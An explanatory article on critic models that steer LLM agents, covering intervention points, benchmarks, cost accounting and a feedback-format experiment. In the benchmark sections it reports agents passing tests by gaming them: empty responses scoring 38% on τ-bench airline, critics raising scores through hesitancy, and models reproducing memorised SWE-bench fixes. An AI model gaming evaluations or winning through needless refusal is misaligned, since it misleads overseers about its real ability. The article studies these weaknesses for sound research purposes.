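# Critic Models That Steer Tool-Using Language Model Agents

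## What a critic model does for an agent that uses tools

A language model agent is a large language model that works through a task by calling tools (a web search, a shell command, a change to a database), reading the results and choosing what to do next. A critic is a separate model call that reads the agent's work and returns feedback on it. The critic steers the agent when this feedback arrives during the task and changes the rest of the work. A critic that mainly proposes next moves is often called an advisor. Most systems with steering critics date from 2025 and 2026, but they grew out of experiments in 2023 and 2024 in which language models criticised finished answers, often their own.

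### The agent loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on work such as changing flight bookings. It simulates an airline with a booking database, a set of tools, a written policy for the agent to follow and a second language model that plays the customer. Suppose the customer bought a basic economy ticket this morning and now wants a later flight. That request is the instruction. The agent asks for the user ID and reservation number, then issues a tool call by writing the name `get_reservation_details` with the reservation number as its argument. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the booking record, which includes the cabin class, the flights and the time of purchase. The record is added to the end of the agent's prompt. The model then reads the whole prompt again and picks its next action, which might be a search for later flights or a question to the customer.

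A step is one action together with its result. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt, and a prefix is the part of a trajectory up to a given step. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) write $s_t$ for the agent's entire input at step $t$: the standing prompt (here the airline's policy and the tool descriptions), the task, and a list of the earlier actions, each followed by its result. The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which let a model alternate between acting and writing out "thoughts", reasoning that changes nothing in the outside world and so produces no result. The list can get very long. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of its coding agent, notes that the agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, with the prompt growing towards the limit of what the model can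 take in.

In the flight example, the airline's policy does not allow an agent to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but the tool that changes flights does not enforce this rule. If the agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, the database accepts the change and the customer is pleased, but the agent has broken the policy and receives no error message. The agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook, which the policy allows within 24 hours of purchase.

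### Where a critic can enter

A critic can stop a tool call before it runs. In *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic receives the history so far, the proposed action, the tools and the rules, and returns a verdict with written reasons. The action runs if the critic accepts it; otherwise the agent receives the reasons and revises. The critic looks for unsupported or invented facts, breaches of the rules and wrong choices of tool; the forbidden flight change would count as a breach. A later warning is of little use when an action can't be undone, as in Saeidi and colleagues' example of refunding the wrong purchase. However, the critic has to judge the call without seeing its result, and checking every action adds at least one model call per step.

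A critic can also review the work between steps, after the latest result is in. The agent receives the critique $c_t$ as another message in its prompt and chooses its next action from $s_t \oplus c_t$ (the prefix with the critique appended) instead of $s_t$. This suits problems that build up over several steps, such as when an agent keeps repeating a failed search or has lost track of the goal. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), on coding agents, starts from the observation that many failures come from flawed reasoning rather than incorrect low-level actions, which is a reason to review more than one command at a time.

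A critic has the most information after the agent has finished an attempt. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the critic reads the attempt and its official score, then gives one or two high-level suggestions. Such advice helps only if there is another attempt. Yao and colleagues ruled out methods of this kind for their airline because a service agent gets one chance with each customer. Saeidi and colleagues also object that a critic writing with hindsight may use later results, or knowledge of what the customer really wanted, to blame the agent for missing something it could not have known at the time.

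### How critics differ

The critic may be weaker than the agent, stronger, or the same model. *Steer, Don't Solve* pairs a small critic with a larger agent and keeps the agent's parameters fixed. The critic is easier to train because it supplies only strategy and leaves the commands and code edits to the agent. A stronger critic might detect errors that the agent cannot, but each call would cost more.

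Critics also vary widely in what information they receive. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) includes a reviewer that sees only what the agent sees, namely the conversation, the policy and the tool descriptions. A critic may instead be given the correct solution, which is fine for producing training data but impossible in real use. In Saeidi and colleagues' work, a teacher model that may see the correct sequence of actions labels the training examples, but the critic trained on those labels never sees that sequence.

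A critic with tools can look up information itself. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic is an agent that runs in a copy of the environment and is instructed to check the work against the live data without changing anything. In the flight example, it could open the reservation and read the fare class, whereas a critic without tools would have to rely on what the agent it was reviewing had already looked up.

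Then there is the form of the feedback. For the forbidden flight change, the usual forms would come out roughly as follows (the wording is invented):

| Form | What the critic would return |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 |
| Warning | This call probably breaks a rule. |
| Structured feedback | Where: the flight-change call. Observed: the ticket is basic economy. Valid instead: cancellation within 24 hours of purchase, then a new booking. |
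| Summarised feedback | You found the right reservation but are treating the ticket as changeable. Read the cancellation rules before promising anything. |
| Corrected action | Ask the customer to confirm a cancellation and a new booking on the later flight. |

Structured feedback has set components, while summarised feedback condenses the trajectory so far into a short judgment or piece of advice. An agent can't act on a score alone, so another procedure has to turn the score into a choice. A corrected action leaves the agent almost nothing to work out, but if the critic is wrong, the agent may well carry out the mistake. Critics often combine these forms. For example, the critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* returns a prose critique, a verdict and, if the verdict is bad, a corrected next step.

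Finally, the system needs a way to decide when the critic intervenes. Polezhaev and colleagues compare three methods: intervening once at a step picked at random from a fixed window, intervening at each step with a fixed probability, and letting the agent call the critic at any time through a tool named `call_critic`. The random methods require no change to the agent's prompt, but they can interrupt too early, too late or when nothing is wrong. Letting the agent decide avoids that, but an agent that has overlooked the basic economy rule has no particular reason to ask for help.

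### Steering, selection and retraining

A critic's judgments have two other uses that are easy to confuse with steering. One is selection, in which the agent makes several complete attempts, the critic scores them, and the system keeps the best. Much of the earlier work on scoring models serves this purpose. Outcome reward models score whole trajectories, process reward models score single steps, and the scores are used to rank candidates or guide a search. Selection is attractive when an attempt uses only computing time, but in a live booking system every attempt changes somebody's reservation, unless the developers can run the attempts in a copy.

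The other use of a critic is retraining, in which the critiques change the agent's parameters. The reviewer in *Beyond Corrected Actions* comments on each step of a customer-service agent after the step has run. These comments become training material, and the reviewer never blocks or undoes a step. Steering doesn't require access to the parameters, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface.

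If retraining works, is a critic at run time still worth having? Polezhaev and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several pieces of evidence. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the task until it stopped improving, froze it, and then trained a critic for it. Success rose from 49.69% to 63.56%. The results of Saeidi and colleagues are more mixed. Adding their critic to their retrained 8-billion-parameter agent raised single-attempt success from 9.5% to 20.5% on airline tasks and from 30.6% to 38.9% on telecom tasks, made no real difference in retail, and lowered telehealth from 37.5% to 32.5%. (The telecom and telehealth sets have only 18 and 20 tasks, so those two changes could easily be noise.)

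### Early history, 2023–2024

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one of two papers from March 2023 that started much of this work, had a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Scores on seven tasks rose by about 20 points on average. Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Scores on maths problems barely changed. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" 94% of the time. The gain grew to more than 5 points when the model could learn from an outside source that its answer was wrong.

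*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes a note on what went wrong, which the actor uses in its next attempt. On ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated households, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, with the household reset before each new trial. For these tasks, the evaluator was a crude rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions.

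Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When the experimenters used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Reflexion's question-answering tests had relied on similar help, since the agent was told after each attempt whether its answer matched the correct one, so criticism alone may not explain its results there. Huang and colleagues also tested a debate between copies of a model, which reached 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent answers.

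Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, took the machinery apart more thoroughly, using number puzzles, graph colouring and planning problems. GPT-4's self-criticism made results worse in nearly every domain, largely because it rejected so many of its own valid solutions. Criticism from a program that checks solutions correctly made results much better. Then they removed the criticism and simply sent GPT-4 the original prompt again until the checker accepted an answer, and most of the gain survived. In other words, a good part of what looked like the benefit of feedback was selection. (These are puzzles where a retry is free. An agent halfway through a booking cannot start over so cheaply, and there the content of the feedback may matter more.)

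*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) found that outside information helped models correct their answers. It let a model check its answers with a search engine or a code interpreter before revising them. Across three question-answering datasets, checking with the search engine raised ChatGPT's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the right answer, by an average of 7.7 points. Without the search engine, ChatGPT gained about 2.3 points on average, and the older model text-davinci-003 had no average gain. The code interpreter made less difference on school maths, where ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with it and 4.5 without it.

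In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic model called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to rate critiques of that code, then used the ratings to train the critic. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

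### Why a separate critic, and why it matters for oversight

Huang and colleagues question self-correction by asking why a model that can recognise its mistake did not give the right answer to begin with. A separate critic might catch mistakes that the agent misses for several reasons. It can have information that the agent lacks, as in CRITIC, or different training, as CriticGPT did. It may also just have the easier job, since it judges one piece of work with a fresh prompt while the agent handles the whole task.

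The last of these is the weakest. It rests on the assumption that checking is easier than doing. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models, and their results with GPT-4 support that doubt. Newer results also suggest that a second look by the same model, without new information, can help or hurt. When Polezhaev and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3-4B criticise another copy of itself, success on MuSiQue rose from 10.4% to 16.1% when the agent had to search Wikipedia, but barely changed when the passages were supplied. On ALFWorld, success fell from 23.8% to 20.2%.

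McAleese and colleagues argue that as models improve, even experts will lose the ability to judge their output reliably and will need models to help them, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. The problem is harder with agents, because nobody is going to read hundreds of tool calls as they happen, and some of those calls have effects outside the computer. A critic can read them all, and because it writes in ordinary language, a person can check its objections afterwards. With CriticGPT, though, a person reviewed the critic's comments before they had any effect. Contractors often rejected some of them, and the teams of contractor and critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while reporting fewer invented ones. When a critic steers an agent directly, a false objection goes straight into the prompt the agent uses to choose its next action.

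## The benchmarks and how cost is counted

Researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the critic and compare the success rates to find out whether the critic's objections help more often than they hurt. Four benchmarks or families of benchmarks recur in this work, covering customer service, software repair, household chores in a text game, and everyday apps. In each, software checks whether the agent succeeded, mostly by examining the final state of the environment.

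### Customer service: τ-bench and its successors

The airline described above is one of two parts of τ-bench and has 50 tasks. The other part is an online shop with 115 tasks. For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction that only the simulated customer sees. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more, but she wants to hear both amounts. Yao and colleagues reworked each instruction until only one final state of the database could be correct under the shop's policy.

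When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with that correct state. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, which for Mei Davis means the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent has to pass both checks but can do so in any way. This makes scoring easy and objective. However, an agent can break a rule and still pass, for instance by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, so a critic that prevents such a breach does not raise the benchmark score.

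*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, for reading and changing the settings of a simulated phone. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode itself, so it has to talk the customer through it. Success depends on the final state, such as whether mobile data works. Tying the customer to the phone also made the customer more reliable, with an error rate of 16% in telecom (6% critical) compared with 40% in retail (12% critical). A critic that reviews only the agent can do little about the customer's errors.

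In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench, which adds a banking domain where the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the right policy. At launch, GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Sierra also repaired more than 75 tasks because outside audits had found many problems in the older domains.

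When an airline customer asks for something the policy forbids, the correct final state is often an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o (35%). A critic could raise an agent's score in the same way, just by making it more hesitant. Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy.

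*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid after repairs. In some, the customer's instruction doesn't make clear which of several payment cards to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the one in the answer key.

Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in how the benchmark's software averaged scores. The software treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and dropped the attempt from the average if the fault persisted. This mainly affected small models, since strong ones rarely produce such output. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its 150 airline attempts with an empty response and still scored 93.3%. When they counted these faults as failures, its score was 28.7%. Under the old method, feedback that helped a stuck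 agent continue could lower its score, because an attempt that would have been dropped could now count as a failure.

### pass^k: succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds in 60% of its attempts might solve the same 60% of tasks every time, or it might succeed and fail unpredictably on all of them. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k") to tell these apart. It is the chance that all $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

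$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of three tasks and succeeds four times on the first, three times on the second and once on the third. Then:

- pass^1 = (4/4 + 3/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 66.7%
- pass^2 = (6/6 + 3/6 + 0/6) / 3 = 50%
- pass^4 = (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 33.3%

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For this agent, pass@4 is 100%. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works.

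In tests by Saeidi and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-32B solved 33.0% of retail tasks on a single attempt but had a pass^4 of only 8.2%. If it had had a 33% chance on every task, pass^4 would have been about 1%, so it must have solved some tasks fairly dependably. A critic's false objections sharply lower pass^4. If they make the agent fail one attempt in ten at a task it otherwise always solves, pass^1 for that task falls to 90%, but pass^4 falls to 66%.

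### Software repair: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, explores the code with tools such as shell commands, and edits it. The edited code must then pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second check that the edit hasn't broken anything that worked before.

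According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions, but the engineers missed many. In a new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs but the description mentions only one. Tests can also be too lenient, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which incorrect repairs passed the tests on 5.2%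 of the problems.

The second problem is leakage. The projects and their fixes are public, and some of them were in models' training data. OpenAI tested for this by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a snippet of the issue, Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a code comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a third fix from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found less leakage.

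When an experiment compares an agent with and without a critic, any leaked knowledge in the agent is present in both sets of runs, but leaked knowledge in the critic is present only in the runs that use it. A large critic that has memorized a fix could pass hints about it to a small agent, and this would look like good advice.

Several newer sets apply the same scheme to other programming languages. SWE-bench Multilingual, introduced in *SWE-smith* (2025), has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, including Java, Rust and PHP. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) covers 13 less common languages with 202 tasks, and the best of nine configurations solved 81.5% of them. *Steer, Don't Solve* uses a third set, Multi-SWE-bench, to test its critic on seven languages absent from the critic's training data.

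### ALFWorld and AppWorld

In ALFWorld, the agent reads a description of a room and a goal, such as heating an egg and putting it on the table. It types commands to move around and handle objects, and it either wins or loses. The usual test set has 134 games in households that don't appear in the training games.

AppWorld is closer to office work. The agent writes Python code that operates simulated versions of nine apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Venmo and Spotify. *ProST* (2025) reports that the average task takes about 50 lines of code and 9.8 calls to the apps. Of the 750 tasks, 168 form the normal test set, and another 417 form a harder one that requires apps the agent has not seen in training. Unit tests check the final state of the apps. In the scoring that *From Uncertainty to Action* reports, the agent gets credit only if every test passes, so feedback can help it pass many more tests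 without changing its score.

Both environments are software that researchers can return to an earlier state. This lets researchers replay an attempt up to a given step, insert a critique there, and see how the rest turns out.

### Where leading models stand

Many of the agents in steering experiments are small open models, and they score far below the best models of 2026.

| Benchmark | An agent without a critic | Leading model |
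|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | Qwen3-4B, 31.3% (Polezhaev and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% (Yano and colleagues) |
| τ-bench retail | Qwen3-4B, 44.7% (Polezhaev and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-397B, 88.9% (Yano and colleagues) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B, 8.8% (*Steer, Don't Solve*) | Claude Fable 5, 95.0% |

The τ-bench scores in the two columns come from different selections of tasks, so only large gaps between them are meaningful. The figure for Claude Fable 5 is from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026), and Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Its 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified is hard to accept as a measure of its ability. If OpenAI's count of 82 faulty problems is right, the model must have passed at least 57 of them by either guessing what the tests required or recalling it.

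Some baselines are higher. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Gemma-4-31B completes 69.0% of AppWorld tasks and 74.5% of ALFWorld tasks without steering. But an agent that solves 8.8% of its tasks has plenty of room to improve, and some of its mistakes, such as repeating a command that keeps failing, are easy for a critic to spot. A ten-point gain for such an agent is weak evidence of how much the same critic would help a leading model.

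### Why 20 to 50 tasks are too few

For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side. At a success rate of 50%, the interval is plus or minus 22 points with 20 tasks, 14 points with 50, and 4 points with 500. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of 60 Python tasks, with an interval from 24% to 48%.

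Repeated attempts only partly reduce the uncertainty in a score, because they average out the variation between runs but not the effect of which tasks are in the set. Polezhaev and colleagues ran their agents eight times on 20 airline tasks and calculated the standard error from the spread between the eight runs. For Qwen3-4B without a critic, it was 1.6 points. That is a fair measure of how repeatable the result is on those 20 tasks, but it is too small for airline tasks in general, because a standard error calculated across the tasks could be as large as 10 points.

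Comparing the agent with and without the critic on the same tasks removes some of this noise, since a hard task is hard in both conditions. However, the comparison then depends on the few tasks whose outcomes change. Suppose that, on 20 tasks, adding a critic turns four failures into successes and one success into a failure. The success rate rises by 15 percentage points, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, five changes would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time.

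### Counting the cost

A study of steering can count several different costs.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Critic tokens | Text the critic reads and writes | Any change in the agent's own work |
| Agent tokens | Text the agent reads and writes, including the prompt it rereads at each step | The critic, and differences in price between models |
| Steps | The agent's actions | The length of the prompt at each step |
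| Dollars | Tokens multiplied by each model's price | Delay, and often the cost of training |
| Waiting time | Minutes until the agent finishes | Computing that happens in parallel |
| Training compute | Processor time and calls to teacher models before first use | The cost of each later use |

The critic's own token count is the easiest figure to report and the most misleading, because the critic's advice changes how many steps the agent takes, and the agent rereads its growing prompt at every step. Suppose an agent's prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per step. Over 40 steps, the agent reads 1.18 million tokens. A critic that reads the work so far after steps 10 and 20 adds 50,000. If its advice lets the agent finish in 30 steps, the agent reads 445,000 fewer tokens, about nine times what the critic read. If the advice leads to extra checks that bring the total to 50 steps,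 the agent reads 545,000 more, about eleven times what the critic read.

*Steer, Don't Solve* adds the agent's and the critic's costs in dollars. One agent's total per problem fell from $0.07 to $0.03 with a small trained critic, while another's rose from $0.05 to $0.28 with a large commercial one. *From Uncertainty to Action* instead counts the extra steps the agent takes because of the feedback, plus the critic's own call converted into an equivalent number of agent steps. When the system goes back to an earlier point and tries again, every step after that point counts as extra.

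Cost also has to be read alongside success, since an agent that gives up early is cheap.

Dollar figures depend heavily on cache discounts, which providers give for the part of a prompt they have already processed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million in the firm's tests. At list prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, the reading would cost about twenty times as much as the writing, but cached tokens are discounted by 98%. Princeton HAL's airline leaderboard leaves caching out of its dollar figures, which makes long attempts look more expensive than they would be in practice. A critic that runs on a different model from the agent can't use the agent's cache, so it pays full price the first time it reads the agent's work.

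Delay matters most when a customer is waiting. Sierra found that some models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy. A critic that must approve each action before it runs delays every step.

Developers train a critic once, so the importance of its training compute depends on how often they use the critic afterwards. Training can take a lot of compute. Polezhaev and colleagues trained each critic on eight H100 processors and, at every training point, ran the agent through the rest of the task 16 times, once for each candidate critique. *From Uncertainty to Action* ran about 82,000 continuations of agents' attempts, and its system learns when to intervene from the resulting table of outcomes.

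## What the feedback message should contain: a text-game experiment

Most studies of critics change several things at once, such as who writes the feedback, what it contains and when it arrives. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) changed only the message and kept the models, tasks and number of attempts the same. A checking program, rather than a critic model, wrote the feedback.

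### The set-up

Ray and Goyal generated 50 small games with TextWorld, a tool for building text adventures. Each game has three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model writes a plan of up to four commands, and the game runs it. If the game rejects a command, the checking program sends the model a message about the failure, and the model writes a new plan for a fresh copy of the game. The model gets four calls in total and succeeds only if one of its plans wins.

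The study used compressed versions of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the main experiment, both models always chose the most likely next word, so repeating a prompt would normally produce the same plan. Any improvement on a retry therefore had to come from a change in the prompt.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The retry prompt always contained the rejected plan, together with one of four messages (paraphrased here):

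| Message | What the model learned about the failure |
|---|---|
| Raw error | Command 1 is not possible at this point in the game. |
| Location and observation, in labelled fields | Type: invalid action. Location: `commands[1]`. Observed: `open chest`. |
| Full information, in prose | The problem is at `commands[1]`. The checker found `open chest` where it expected one of these: `close type 4 chest`, … , `take spork from type 4 chest`. |
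| Full information, in labelled fields | The same fields as in the second message, plus "expected", with the same list of commands. |

The list had 12 commands, all valid at the point where the plan failed. The numbering starts from zero, so "command 1" is the second command. A model reading the raw error could easily look for the fault in the wrong place. The second message removes that ambiguity by quoting the command.

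Given the fourth message, the model next planned to go east, examine the chest and then `take spork from type 4 chest`, which won the game. It copied that last command from the list, which contained the winning move in the exact wording that the game accepts.

### Content and layout

| Message | Qwen: solved on first call | Qwen: solved within four | Llama: solved on first call | Llama: solved within four |
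|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Location and observation | 11 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| Full information, prose | 9 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| Full information, fields | 9 | 36 | 7 | 29 |

All counts are out of 50. Replacing the raw error with the full prose message, which adds all the extra content together, produced a gain of 42 percentage points for both models, with a 95% interval from 28 to 56. To isolate the effect of the list of valid commands, Ray and Goyal compared the two messages that use labelled fields, since only one of them includes the list. The list added 36 points for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

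The location and the observation helped very little without the list. Qwen solved four more games with them than with the raw error, but it was already three games ahead after the first call, before it had received any feedback. (The first prompts differed slightly because they included the name of the feedback method.) After receiving feedback, Qwen solved seven games with the location and observation and six with the raw error. Llama solved one with the location and observation and two with the raw error.

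To isolate layout, they compared the two full messages, one with labelled fields in JSON format and one in prose. Qwen solved one more game with the fields than with prose, and Llama solved the same number with both. The intervals for the difference run from −8 to +12 points for Qwen and from −12 to +12 for Llama, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. Both models used fewer calls with the fields, 130 instead of 147 for Qwen and 149 instead of 161 for Llama. The labelled version also included a failure type that the prose lacked, so this reduction may not come from the layout alone.

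The list nearly eliminated invalid commands but left a good deal of bad planning. With the raw error, 35 of Qwen's 36 unsolved games ended on an invalid command. With the full prose message, only 2 of 15 did, and most of the 15 ended with a plan that the game could run but that didn't win.

Better feedback helped Qwen more than extra attempts did. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen solved four with the raw error, whether it had four calls or eight. With the full fields, it solved 11 with four calls and 12 with eight. The ordering also held when Qwen's choice of words was somewhat random. In three runs over 20 games, Qwen solved 6, 6 and 5 with the raw error, 14, 13 and 14 with full prose, and 14, 16 and 14 with full fields.

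### What the experiment leaves open

The checking program can list every valid move because it can read the state of the game. Few real tasks make this possible. In the airline example, software could list the tools that the agent can call, but the tool for changing flights accepts changes that the policy forbids, so the list would include the mistake. A critic would have to read the policy and work out the valid options itself.

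The games also suit a list of valid commands unusually well. When a quest takes only two steps, a list of 12 commands may well include the one that finishes it, as happened with the spork. Ray and Goyal did not try longer lists or a different order. They also did not test the list without the location and observation, so it might have worked just as well alone.

They also ran a small check on 15 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The checking program had access to one test per task, and the full set stayed hidden until the end. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test on all 15 tasks, so the program never sent any feedback. One of those answers failed the hidden tests and was never corrected. This shows that even an ideal message can't help if the checker doesn't detect the failure, but it doesn't show whether structured feedback helps with code.

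Two other studies from 2026 support the idea that specific content matters. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied tools that fail silently, for example by returning a negative price. Their program checks each result against rules, most of which it learned from normal runs. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a note that names the rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. On 80 tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In separate tests, a warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning, and extra detail about the fault made no detectable difference. The agent already had every listed tool in its prompt, so the benefit came from narrowing the choice.

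In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered questions about what a machine must do under a set of requirements, and a logic solver checked the answers. Accuracy was 55.4% without feedback and 58.5% when the model learned only that its answer was wrong. It rose to 80.0% when the message listed the violated requirements, and to 98.5% when the message also gave a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the answer failed. A counterexample is closer to an observation than to a list of valid answers, so a good description of the error can sometimes be enough.

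### Two results that point the other way

Stechly and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2024 experiments. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each problem, and a correct checking program returned one of three messages: that the answer was wrong, what the first error was, or what all the errors were. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved, and its last two columns show the results of repeating the original prompt.

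| Problem | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | Same prompt, 15 tries | Same prompt, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (reach 24 from four numbers) | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld (stack blocks in a given order) | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld (the same, with disguised names) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In three of the four domains, richer messages made no difference beyond the noise expected with 100 problems, and 25 tries with the original prompt did at least as well as any of them. Those tries also took little compute because the prompt never grew. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised success by 27 points, well above what repeated sampling achieved.

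Coding agents produce such long trajectories that developers often have a model condense the older steps into a summary. For the second result, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tried adding criticism to these summaries. After condensing 21 steps, the summarising model wrote up to two reflections, each describing one problem and one or two ways to fix it. Its instructions included considering whether the agent was repeating itself without making progress and what it had not yet tried. In the prompt's worked example, login tokens expire after about half an hour although they are set to last an hour, and the agent has spent six steps building a way to renew them. The reflection recommends finding out why they expire early.

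On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-4.1-mini, the reflections did not raise the share of tasks solved. The agent took more steps than with ordinary summaries, and the cost went up. Lindenbauer and colleagues think the reflections led the agent to explore alternatives when it should have stopped. Ordinary summaries could have a similar effect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average run took 52 steps when the system summarised old work and 44 when it blanked out old tool results, and the agent solved about 36% of the tasks either way.

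This test was less controlled than the TextWorld experiment because the new prompt also dropped the summary's sections on completed and pending work, and an agent without that information might well take more steps. With 150 tasks, the test could also have missed a gain of a few points.

### What could reconcile them

Stechly and colleagues' results conflict with the TextWorld experiment less than they seem to. Their richer messages named the error, for instance that two connected points had the same colour, but never listed valid alternatives. They were equivalent to Ray and Goyal's second message, which also achieved almost nothing. In Blocksworld, the exception, the message might explain that the agent can't pick up the red block because something is on top of it, and anyone who knows about blocks can see the remedy. The benefit disappeared in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic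 but gives the actions names like "feast" and "succumb". A description of the error seems to help when the model can work out a valid next move from it, and a list of valid moves makes that step unnecessary.

A newer study of database queries, *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026), partly supports this reading. It tested a system that translates questions into queries and retries the ones that fail. Across 2,471 questions and six models, the rate of exact matches was 19.9% with the database's own error messages and 20.9% with hints that a model wrote after checking the database's structure. The model that corrected the queries already had a description of that structure in its prompt, so the hints may have given it little new information. However, the ToolMaze agents also had their options in the prompt, and pointing to a few of them still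 helped. The results may differ because a database error usually identifies the faulty part of the query, whereas a silent tool failure leaves the agent with many places to look.

The two studies disagree about resampling. When Prokopiou and colleagues used the same number of calls for parallel attempts, quality fell by 10–11%. Stechly and colleagues' checker could recognise a correct answer whenever one appeared, but a database can only show that a query ran and returned something, which may be the wrong data. Ray and Goyal had a reliable checker but never tested repeated sampling from the original prompt, so it is unknown how much of their 42-point gain more varied guessing could have matched.

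The coding task also differs from the game in that an agent that has misdiagnosed a bug has no short list of valid alternatives to choose from, and each suggestion it follows uses up more steps. In the game, a rejected command has only a handful of valid replacements, and a failed plan does no harm because the game restarts.

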